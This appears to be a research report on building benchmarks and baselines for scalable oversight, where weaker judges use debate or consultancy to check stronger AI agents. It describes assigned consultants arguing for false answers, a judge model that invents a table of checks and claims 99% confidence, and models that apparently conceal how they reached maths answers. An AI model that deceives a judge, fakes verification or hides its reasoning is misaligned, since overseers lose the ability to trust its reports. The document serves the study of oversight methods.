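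Recchia and colleagues then asked models to say whether each solution was correct or flawed, and to name the flaw if there was one. On the medical answers, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right verdict 45% of the time, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini 84%, and a single clinician 58%. On the programs, Llama reached 68%, o3-mini 97% and a human programmer 98%. A later version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows the percentage of flawed items on which each model named the same error as the expert.

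| Flawed item | Llama 3.3 70B | o3-mini | Best model, 2026 version | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | 5 | 66 | 80 | 34 |
| Science solution | 31 | 62 | 69 | not tested |
| Theorem solution | 48 | 75 | 87 | not tested |
| Argument for the wrong verdict on a program | 33 | 60 | 77 | 60 |
| Faulty argument for the right verdict on a program | 7 | 24 | 40 | 26 |

Llama rejected about 38 of the 160 flawed medical answers, but in only eight did it name the error the expert had marked. An experimenter who checked only the answer key would have credited it with all 38. GPT-4o rejected about 137 of 183 flawed science solutions and named the marked error in 75, or 55% of its rejections. For o3-mini, the share was 64%. These figures probably understate how often the models rejected a solution for a good reason, because a solution can contain a second error that the expert didn't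 mark, and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched. The clinician's 34% suggests that even competent readers describe the same error differently.

The bottom row is the hardest case for both people and models. Readers are apparently less likely to look for faults in an argument when they agree with its conclusion. This matters for debate because the debater with the right answer can argue badly, and a judge who accepts the bad argument still gets a full score.

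### Trouble with the labels

Ten clinicians reviewed the medical questions, two per question, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each. They could search the web, yet each agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues had picked questions so that GPT-4 contradicted the key on 80% of them. Choosing questions this way overrepresents mistakes in the key, so the low agreement doesn't mean that almost half the key is wrong.

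Suppose that 30 of the answer keys in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and that a model answers correctly 85% of the time. The model will disagree with about 146 of the 970 correct keys and at least 25 of the 30 wrong ones. Wrong keys make up 3% of the set but about 15% of the questions on which the model and the key disagree. Choosing questions that a strong model "fails" is a common way to make a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of wrong keys.

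The clinicians had also read GPT-4's long answer before giving their own, without seeing the key. On the first 149 questions, one of them agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time, although GPT-4's answer matched the key on only about a fifth of the whole set. Recchia and colleagues then told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. On the remaining 170, the same clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no significant change. The experts meant to supply the ground truth may thus have been in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. Experimenters can avoid this by collecting the experts' answers before showing them the agent's.

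Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 questions on which neither clinician had chosen the answer in the key, and used the other 222. They could not tell whether the key was wrong, the question was very hard, or the mostly British clinicians followed different standards from the American exam. The rule therefore removes faulty questions but also some sound, difficult ones, which a benchmark needs most.

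Reviewers also disputed labels in formal subjects. One of the two Lojban reviewers objected that neither answer was grammatical in 18 of the 48 questions, because speakers disagree about whether breaking certain rules makes a sentence ungrammatical. Across CELS, reviewers agreed on 80% to 84% of sentences, and the researchers excluded the rest from scoring. Test cases had already confirmed every bug inserted into the programs, but the two human reviewers still disagreed with each other or with the original label on 32 programs, and a university lecturer decided those labels.

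The arguments about the programs were much less reliable than the labels. For each program, Recchia and colleagues had a GPT-4 model write one argument that it worked and one that it didn't. Reviewers found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that supported the right verdict, so about half of these would be poor examples of honest argument. Checking that an answer is right evidently doesn't ensure that the reasons given for it are sound, though newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

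### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated once the best models score about as high as it allows. This can happen quickly, as it did with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61% of the puzzles alone and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63%, which left plenty of wrong answers for a judge to catch. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had full or nearly full marks across the ARC-AGI tests, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

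Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, tests models on interactive games and did not stay difficult for much longer. Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the models tested at launch, 0.50%, according to R&D World. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. The higher score came with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Published scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a question suits a particular agent, and experimenters need to test the agent with the software they will use in the benchmark.

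Recchia and colleagues point out that a saturated collection is still useful, because experimenters can choose a weak judge and a mid-range agent to test on it. But this is an easier test, so a protocol's success on it is weaker evidence about the most capable systems. Lojban was the only *FindTheFlaws* subject on which every model in the first version fell clearly short of the human experts. In the 2026 version, o3 named 86.6% of the marked Lojban errors, and the expert named 86.7%.

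With a strong agent, open consultancy and open debate also produce few informative cases. An agent that is right 98% of the time gives only two or three wrong answers in 128 questions, too few to show whether the judge can catch them. Assigned debate avoids this problem by making one debater defend a wrong answer, but the experimenter then needs wrong answers that the agent can defend well. Assigned debate also doesn't show how the judge handles mistakes the agent makes when it chooses its own answer.

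Switching off the agent's written reasoning may not make easy questions difficult again. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which examines what the model can do without a chain of thought, reports accuracy of at least 98% on ten benchmarks. Competition programming remained more difficult for smaller models. The five open models that Elasky and colleagues used scored between 52% and 74% on CodeContests+ on their own, so neither the judges nor the agents were close to a perfect score.

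### Leakage into training data

Questions and answers from a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models. If the judge has memorised the answers, it scores well by answering directly, and no protocol seems to help. If only the agent has memorised them, the benchmark appears to have a capability gap, but the agent may be unable to explain its answers. A debate would then test whether the agent can invent a justification.

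A web search can't rule out that a model was trained on the questions. Recchia and colleagues confirmed that the answers to their medical questions did not appear on the first page of Google results in May 2024. That made it harder for the clinicians to look up an answer, but the questions came from a dataset published in 2021, which could have been in a model's training data. *FindTheFlaws* is itself public, so future models may have learned where its errors are.

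New material is safer. A program can generate fresh logic problems or Lojban sentences for each experiment, and experimenters can have new fictional settings written, like the continents described earlier. Generated questions tend to be narrow, though. Experimenters can also keep good questions private, but outsiders then can't check them for bad labels.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Final answers in mathematics are easy to check, which makes the subject attractive for these benchmarks. Elasky and colleagues dropped it after pilot debates because solutions often reached a correct answer through steps that made no sense, and their judge had to rule only on whether the final answer was correct.

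Elasky and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the answers, so they collected olympiad problems released within the previous few months and called the set Uncontaminated Math Olympiad 2026. The same thing happened on the new problems, most obviously with the Qwen models. The researchers conclude that the models were hiding how they had arrived at their answers, and that debate can't supervise final answers in mathematics if the judge learns nothing about the result when a step is refuted.

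In such a debate, a critic who correctly points out that step three is nonsense would lead a careful judge to reject a correct answer. The verdict would count as wrong under the answer key, and training on the verdicts would teach the critic not to point out bad steps. In the coat question, for example, someone who writes that the cut leaves 65 euros and that a quarter of 60 is 10 will still arrive at the correct answer of 75.

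The pilot report is short and gives no figures, so it's hard to say how common the problem was. Using recent olympiad problems reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it, because they often resemble older ones. However, the four flawed theorem solutions with correct answers and the 323 faulty arguments about programs show the same mismatch between reasoning and results.

Elasky and colleagues propose grading mathematical solutions with a rubric, a list of points that a sound solution must establish. A critic could then attack one point and the judge could check it, much as a judge can check a counterexample to a program. This would bring the verdict closer to what the debaters are arguing about. However, someone would have to write and check a rubric for every problem, so mathematics would lose much of the convenience that made it attractive to experimenters.

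### Subjects without an answer key

Scalable oversight matters most for work that nobody can check against an answer key, such as deciding which research to pursue. A benchmark for such work can use agreement among experts instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is preferred by experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs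 drawn from 50 proposals.

The filtering was necessary because the first scores were almost useless as an answer key. Before discussion, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Keeping only strongly confident judgements made after discussion raised agreement to 68%. With the minimum difference in scores also applied, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time.

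Even a perfect judge would disagree with some of these labels. If two researchers are each right with probability *r* and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². An agreement rate of 77% implies an *r* of about 87%, so a judge who always knew the better proposal would match the labels only about 87% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because researchers with similar training may make the same mistakes and agree on a wrong answer.

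In transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal, which more careful reading could have prevented. Careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes research valuable. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models did little written reasoning and could not search the web. The time estimate fits the schedule, which allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for 15 proposals.

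The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would have a standard error of about five points, so only Fable 5 was above chance by more than noise would easily explain, and only narrowly. At low reasoning effort, Fable 5 matched only 48%. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to.

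It's unclear whether the models lack judgement or the labels mostly reflect the tastes of ten people. Either way, *TASTE* can't yet serve as a sandwiching benchmark with researchers as judges, because no model has outperformed them at the task. It could be used to test whether a critic's comments bring a weaker judge closer to the researchers' view, though a protocol that succeeded might only have taught the judge what researchers like.

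Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench from 1,099 real research proposals. They used peer reviewers' assessments as labels and collected separate expert judgements on 327 of the proposals. Reviewers can share the blind spots of other experts. Some studies that Baig and colleagues cite use experimental results instead, which comes closer to a real answer key. This approach is limited to proposals that someone has the resources to carry out, and a good idea can still fail because of bad luck or poor execution.

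## Measuring the gap before running the test

Once the questions and answer key are ready, experimenters have to confirm that the judge is weaker than the agent on those questions. A model's name or size doesn't establish this. Elasky and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B solved 65.2% of the programming problems in CodeContests+ alone and gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7%, although gpt-oss-120B has more than three times as many parameters. They used Qwen3.5-35B as the weaker judge in one pairing and as the stronger agent in another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than twice as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as Opus 4.5, despite their similar names.

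Experimenters can measure the gap in four other ways, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | How to get it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| General rating | Look it up on a public leaderboard | The task may need other skills |
| Solo score | Both models answer the benchmark's questions alone | Judging an answer differs from finding one |
| Skill in the role | Each model plays judge and agent against many others | Why a model does well in the role |
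| Telling right answers from wrong ones | Judge and critic mark the same solutions separately | Whether the judge uses what the critic tells it |

### From a general rating to skill at oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model's general rating relates to its skill at oversight. It takes the general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues suspect that some outliers in their results occur because votes reward replies that people like. Model size is also a poor guide to these ratings. In a forum post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the study's first authors, Subhash, Josh and David, list Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters at 1,192 points, slightly above Qwen 2 with 72 billion at 1,187.

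The ratings follow the Elo system, which comes from chess and predicts from the difference between two ratings how often one player will beat the other. Engels and colleagues applied it to oversight by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They had models play both roles against each other and gave each model a separate rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer should win this share of games:

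1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Suppose a judge rated 1,000 faces an agent rated 1,400. The exponent is 1, so the judge should win one game in 11, or about 9%. If the judge is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and it should win about 91% of games. A judge 100 points behind should win about 36%.

Engels and colleagues convert a general rating to a role rating using a straight line with a plateau at each end. Below a general rating *g*₁, a model can't play the game properly, and its role rating stays at a low level *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and a higher rating *g*₂, the role rating of a model with general rating *g* is *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁), where *α* is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, a model rated 100 points higher on the leaderboard has a role rating 50 points higher. Above *g*₂, a model already plays as well as the game allows, so its role rating stops rising.

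The researchers checked this shape on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting upward, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. The researchers asked each model to write a program that plays the game. Weak models often wrote programs that broke the rules, and the strongest wrote programs that played perfectly, so both plateaus appeared.

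Two models on the same plateau are a poor pairing because they have no gap in that role, however far apart they are on the leaderboard. A judge on the lower plateau isn't useful either, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the study by Kenton and colleagues, may have been on it.

### The slopes in the debate game

In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and its opponent is a pair of debaters, who argue for opposing answers over three rounds. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets and based their main result on TruthfulQA. The judge's rating in the game rose with its general rating, while the debaters' rating hardly changed.

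If these slopes are right, the effect of a 200-point general gap depends on how the experimenter creates it. Choosing a weaker judge makes wrong verdicts more likely, while creating the same gap with a stronger agent leaves the judge's accuracy almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues consider the slopes promising because they suggest that a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters, but there are less encouraging explanations. The same model plays both the honest and the dishonest debater, so a stronger model may improve both sides and the effects may cancel out. On TruthfulQA, the judge also sees everything the debaters see, and a stronger judge may know more of the answers. The role rating doesn't distinguish that knowledge from skill at following a debate. Results on QuALITY and PrOntoQA were similar, though noisier on PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, both lines were mostly flat, so the slopes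 depend on the questions even within one protocol.

### Nested oversight

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the model that people want to supervise. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

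Adding a step makes each gap smaller but also adds a chance to fail. Suppose a game favours overseers so much that they win ten times out of 11 against an equally capable model, and the slope is 1 for both sides. Against a model 400 general points stronger, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway up, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the chain of two succeeds 58%. A chain of three succeeds 56% of the time and a chain of four 52%, so two steps are best here.

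Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain for debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points (51.4% in an earlier version of the paper). This was the highest figure among their four games, which also included Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. The estimate for Wargames was below 10%. But a judge who guessed between two answers would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The games also differ in their rules and in the chance of winning by luck, which makes a ranking of the four hard to interpret.

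The estimate also extends beyond the data, since the models Subhash and colleagues list range from 1,103 to 1,377 points and no two are 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the straight lines don't level off. It also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in one step could make the next more likely to fail.

### Elo numbers from different papers

Elo ratings from different papers aren't comparable. Adding 500 points to every player's rating doesn't change the predicted results, so the starting level is arbitrary. Researchers can also choose a divisor other than 400, which stretches or shrinks every difference between ratings.

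The ratings may not describe the same ability. In the debate game of Engels and colleagues, the judge's rating depends on correct verdicts. Khan and colleagues rate a debater's persuasiveness only by how often the judge picks its answer, as do Kenton and colleagues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives a model separate ratings for arguing with and against its prior view. A 100-point lead in persuasiveness could make oversight easier or harder, depending on whether the more persuasive debater is defending the truth. Experimenters should therefore compare two models only on ratings from the same set of games.

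### Five pairings of agent and judge

A model's solo score on the benchmark's own questions is easy to obtain and more specific than a leaderboard rating. Elasky and colleagues measured solo scores for five pairings, on either 976 problems from CodeContests+ or the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. They then compared open consultancy with proposer-critic debate, in which the agent model played both roles.

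The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved alone and debate's gain over open consultancy in macro-F1 points. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of those verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it).

| Agent and judge | Task | Agent alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
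|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

The agent solved more problems than the judge in every pairing, but debate clearly helped in only three. On the programming problems, you could not have predicted from solo scores which pairing would benefit. The gap between agent and judge was almost the same in the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points), but only the larger Qwen pair gained much from debate. The smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap of 13.2 points and showed no gain, though the experiment could have missed gains of less than three to five points in this pair and the gpt-oss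 pair. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge's instructions were simpler.

Debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge wrongly accepted a solution in 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy and 8.7% in debate, while wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5%. Wrong acceptances also fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for the Gemini and Opus judges. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In these three pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether the judge saw only that message or the full debate.

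### Telling right solutions from wrong ones

In this format, the critic and the judge both classify an existing solution as right or wrong, and neither has to find one. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution.

They also tested a more familiar explanation, that a critic is useful if it is better at checking solutions than at finding them. All five agent models were better at checking. They solved 60% to 74% of problems but correctly judged 76% to 91% of solutions when acting as critics. This advantage can't be enough on its own, because two of the five pairings showed no clear gain from debate.

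The error rates that Elasky and colleagues publish allow a rough calculation of both advantages, in percentage points.

| Agent and judge | Critic's advantage over the judge as a classifier | Critic's advantage at verifying over solving | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +19 | +16 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +16 | +28 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +12 | +18 | +15.7 |
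| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −6 | +12 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +1 | +11 | −0.2 |

The critic's advantage over the judge was large in the three pairings that benefited and close to zero or negative in the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that this advantage tracks the gains and that the critic's advantage at verifying over solving does not. The second claim is less secure. The advantage at verifying was positive in all five pairings, but it was also larger in the three that benefited, at 16 points or more against 11 and 12 in the others. Perhaps a pairing benefits only when that advantage is large enough.

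The stronger evidence comes from a follow-up in which only the judge changed. Elasky and colleagues gave the programming transcripts from the larger Qwen pair to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Compared with the smaller judge, its macro-F1 rose from 66.1 to 80.1 when it saw only the solution, from 69.2 to 80.5 with consultancy, and from 83.3 to 83.7 with debate. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge already scored well without debate. A benchmark that used this judge could make debate look nearly useless, although the arguments were the same.

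### Judges that check and judges that defer

A better critic helps only if the judge uses its objections well. To study this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts with a fixed questionnaire. One question was whether the judge had checked for itself, for example by tracing the program on an input, or had only repeated the participants' claims.

When the judges in the three successful pairings reached a correct verdict, they had done their own checking 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. When the gpt-oss judge was correct, it had done so in 82% of consultancies, but only 31% of debates and 16% of cases where it saw only the critic's first message. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. Nobody checked the reviewer's labels by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but small labelling inconsistencies could not explain a fall from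 82% to 16%.

One of the successful debates was about a program for building trees, which are networks that branch out from a single root. The problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node is connected directly to the root. With three nodes, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.

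Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, traced the program with three nodes and a total of 3, and rejected the program. The judge only needed to know how to check one small case, not how to solve the original problem.

In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was 0. The program printed 4, but the right output was 1. The critic wrongly claimed that it printed 0, but running or tracing the program would still have revealed the error. Instead, the judge wrote a table of checks in which it credited the program with a special rule for the input 0 that the program did not have. The judge accepted the program and reported 99% confidence.

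The failed debate shows why experimenters need to read some transcripts. A table of checks looks like careful work, and a reader who didn't compare it with the program would probably conclude that this judge verifies claims.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Three benefited and two didn't, so a measure unrelated to debate would still rank those three highest one time in ten by chance. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking also rose and fell together, so it is impossible to tell whether both are necessary. Both may just be signs of more capable models. The two types of task also involved different models, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of the pairing.

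### Errors that judge and agent share

Two models can have very different solo scores and still make many of the same mistakes. If an agent and its judge both believe that a 25% price cut and a 25% price rise cancel out, the agent will answer that an 80-euro coat still costs 80 euros after both changes, and the judge will accept it. A critic from the same model as the proposer may well agree. Elasky and colleagues used such a critic in every pairing, with a judge from the same developer. According to their error rates, the Opus critic accepted about half of the wrong solutions that Opus had proposed, although the figures don't show whether shared blind spots or hard puzzles caused this.

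A simple measure compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Suppose an agent answers 80% of two-option questions correctly and a judge 70%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, or 62% in total. If the total is actually 80%, the excess is 18 points out of a possible 38, which gives a score of 0.47. A score of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means complete overlap.

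In that example, the agent gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong, and the judge would make the same mistake on 15 of them. If their errors were independent, the judge would make the same mistake on only six. The solo scores are identical in both cases, but of the 20 questions the agent gets wrong, the judge starts out with the right answer to five in the first case and 14 in the second.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure for questions with more than two options. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They then tested whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judge models, given no answer key, marked free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The researchers used multiple-choice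 versions of the same questions to measure each model's actual accuracy and how similar its errors were to the judge's.

Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama had scored 51%.

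Choosing a judge from another developer may reduce the problem but won't necessarily remove it. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable models shared more errors. If the trend continues, independent judges will become harder to find as agents improve.

These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. They also tested judges that marked answers without a debate. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater has to attack the wrong answer even if it would have chosen that answer, so it may expose a mistake that all the models share. In proposer-critic debate, the critic is free to agree, so a shared mistake is more likely to go unmentioned.

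### Accepting or rejecting a pairing

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking the critic's advantage and the judge's behaviour on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. The procedure below adds solo scores and shared errors to their check.

1. Set aside a few hundred questions with known answers that the main test won't use. Run both models with the same instructions, tools and reasoning settings as in the main test.
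2. Have both models answer alone. Reject the pairing if the judge does about as well as the agent. If the gap comes from a hidden text, the judge should do little better than guess without the text and well with it. A judge that fails even with the text is too weak.
3. For proposer-critic debate, have the agent write solutions, and let the critic and the judge mark them separately. Continue only if the critic is clearly better. If the two disagree on 30 out of 100 solutions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is more than five points, so even a ten-point advantage could be luck. This step doesn't transfer neatly to debates with assigned sides, where the debaters don't choose a verdict.
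4. Show the judge one critique of each solution and read a sample of its verdicts beside the solutions. Look for cases where the critic names a specific error, and see whether the judge traces it. Reject a judge that mostly repeats claims or invents its checks.
5. Count how often the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent, and compare this with the number expected from their solo scores. If the overlap is much larger, try a judge from another developer and measure again.
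6. Set the thresholds for these steps before looking at the results, and publish the rejected pairings with the reason for each. Otherwise, readers may take a gain found only in favourable pairings as typical of the protocol.

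## Choosing what to compare a protocol with

Once experimenters have paired a judge with a clearly stronger agent, they still have to choose a baseline for measuring improvement. In the QuALITY experiment of Khan and colleagues, model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate. That is 28 percentage points better than the same judges did alone, 22 points better than with a consultant, and 16.5 points worse than when they could read the story.

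| Baseline | What the judge has | What a win over it proves | What can make the win too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and the options | The agents told the judge something useful | A judge that could only guess |
| Direct answering with the hidden text | Everything the agent has read | The protocol works better than reading the source | A judge that handles long texts badly |
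| Assigned consultancy | One agent's case, for the wrong answer half the time | A second agent protects the judge from a dishonest one | A judge that believes whatever it hears |
| Open consultancy | One agent's case for the answer it prefers | An opponent adds something to the agent's own explanation | An agent that is often wrong |

### The judge alone

The difficulty of beating direct answering depends on the gap between the judge and the agent. If the experimenter hides a text from the judge, its accuracy starts near 50%, and a single genuine quotation on the right point may be enough to raise that. A win then shows little more than that information reached the judge. When the judge can see everything, it already has an answer of its own, and the agents' arguments have to improve on it. Kenton and colleagues call beating direct answering a key challenge for future evaluations of debate.

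Restoring the hidden text gives the judge everything it was missing, so few protocols should beat this baseline. It is more useful for measuring how much of the possible improvement a protocol achieves. In the QuALITY experiment, reading the story raised the judges' accuracy by 44.5 points. Debate achieved 63% of that gain and consultancy 13%.

When the judge is weaker because it is less capable, there is no withheld text to give back to it for comparison. The closest substitute is the agent's own accuracy, which is what people would get by accepting all of its answers. If the judge's accuracy after hearing the agent is lower than that, the judge has overruled more right answers than wrong ones.

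### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Suppose the judge in an assigned consultancy accepts a share *s* of the consultant's right answers and a share *t* of its wrong ones. Because the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is (*s* + 1 − *t*)/2. If the judge finds right and wrong consultants equally convincing, then *s* = *t* and its accuracy is 50%, however much it knew beforehand.

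Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge. For example, suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly on its own. With a consultant, it gives in on half the questions and gets 50% of those right. It keeps its own opinion on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 60%. In a debate, it finds both sides equally convincing, falls back on its own opinion, and scores 70%. Debate scores ten points higher than consultancy, but only a comparison with direct answering, where the judge answers alone, would show that the judge learned nothing from the debate.

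A judge that asks good questions can do better against a dishonest consultant. In one transcript that Kenton and colleagues published, the question was when a computer program first beat a professional at the board game Go. The consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, argued for 1996. The judge, another copy of the same model, asked for a source and the names of the program and the player. The consultant eventually named a program but never an opponent, and the judge chose the correct answer, 2016.

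Even if debate really does beat assigned consultancy, the second agent could be helping in two ways. The judge always hears the case for the right answer, and somebody attacks the case for the wrong one. Experimenters can separate these benefits with *double consultancy*, in which two consultants defend opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments. If debate does no better than double consultancy, rebuttals add nothing. *Confirmation bias* reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in earlier work that trained models to debate.

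Debate's lead over consultancy also depends on how well the agent can argue for something false. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 was not good enough at arguing or deceiving a judge, or that their instructions failed to bring out these abilities. Human debaters, who were more skilled, made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. *Confirmation bias* reports a similar pattern among models, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy can therefore grow between model generations only because the baseline gets worse.

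Assigned consultancy is still worth running. Michael and colleagues chose the even split so that the judge would start with the same odds as in a debate, although they note that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time. Assigned consultancy is also the only one of the four baselines that tests deliberate deception, because an open consultant's wrong answers are usually sincere mistakes.

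Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, whereas the experiments that favoured debate assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. Elasky and colleagues consider open consultancy the cleaner baseline because it lacks a critic but doesn't force the agent to defend something it would reject. Their simplest baseline, which gives the judge the proposed solution without a defence, resembles ordinary automated grading. With the larger Qwen pair, it scored only about three points below consultancy, so nearly all of debate's gain came from the critic.

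### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these baselines in 2024, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the agents in the main experiments and was also one of the four judges. The nine tasks contained 1,152 questions, and the researchers repeated their runs under so many settings that the study took about five million model calls, more than 4,000 per question. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, five hid nothing, and one used images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process. The researchers ran consultancy twice per question, once for each answer.

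The study shows its accuracies in charts and has no table of exact figures, so the table below gives the direction of each difference, along with the p-values that the researchers state in their discussion. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two protocols were equally good. The researchers treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Task type | Judge | Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Debate compared with direct answering |
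|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Gemma 7B | Better | No better |
| Hidden text | The other three | Better | Better |
| Nothing hidden | Gemma 7B | Better | Worse |
| Nothing hidden | GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Nothing hidden | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |
| Images | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

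The evidence on images is less clear than it looks from the third column alone, which makes debate appear to work everywhere. The main text calls consultancy significantly worse than debate on images, but the appendix says the p-value for that comparison was not low.

The last column is much less favourable. Debate clearly helped only where the judge lacked a text, and even then every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that information "is best used directly, even by a weak model". Where nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly, and a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when several judges were tested. The researchers say consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A clear win over direct answering, or even a result as good as reading the text, would have been strong evidence for debate, but they say they found neither.

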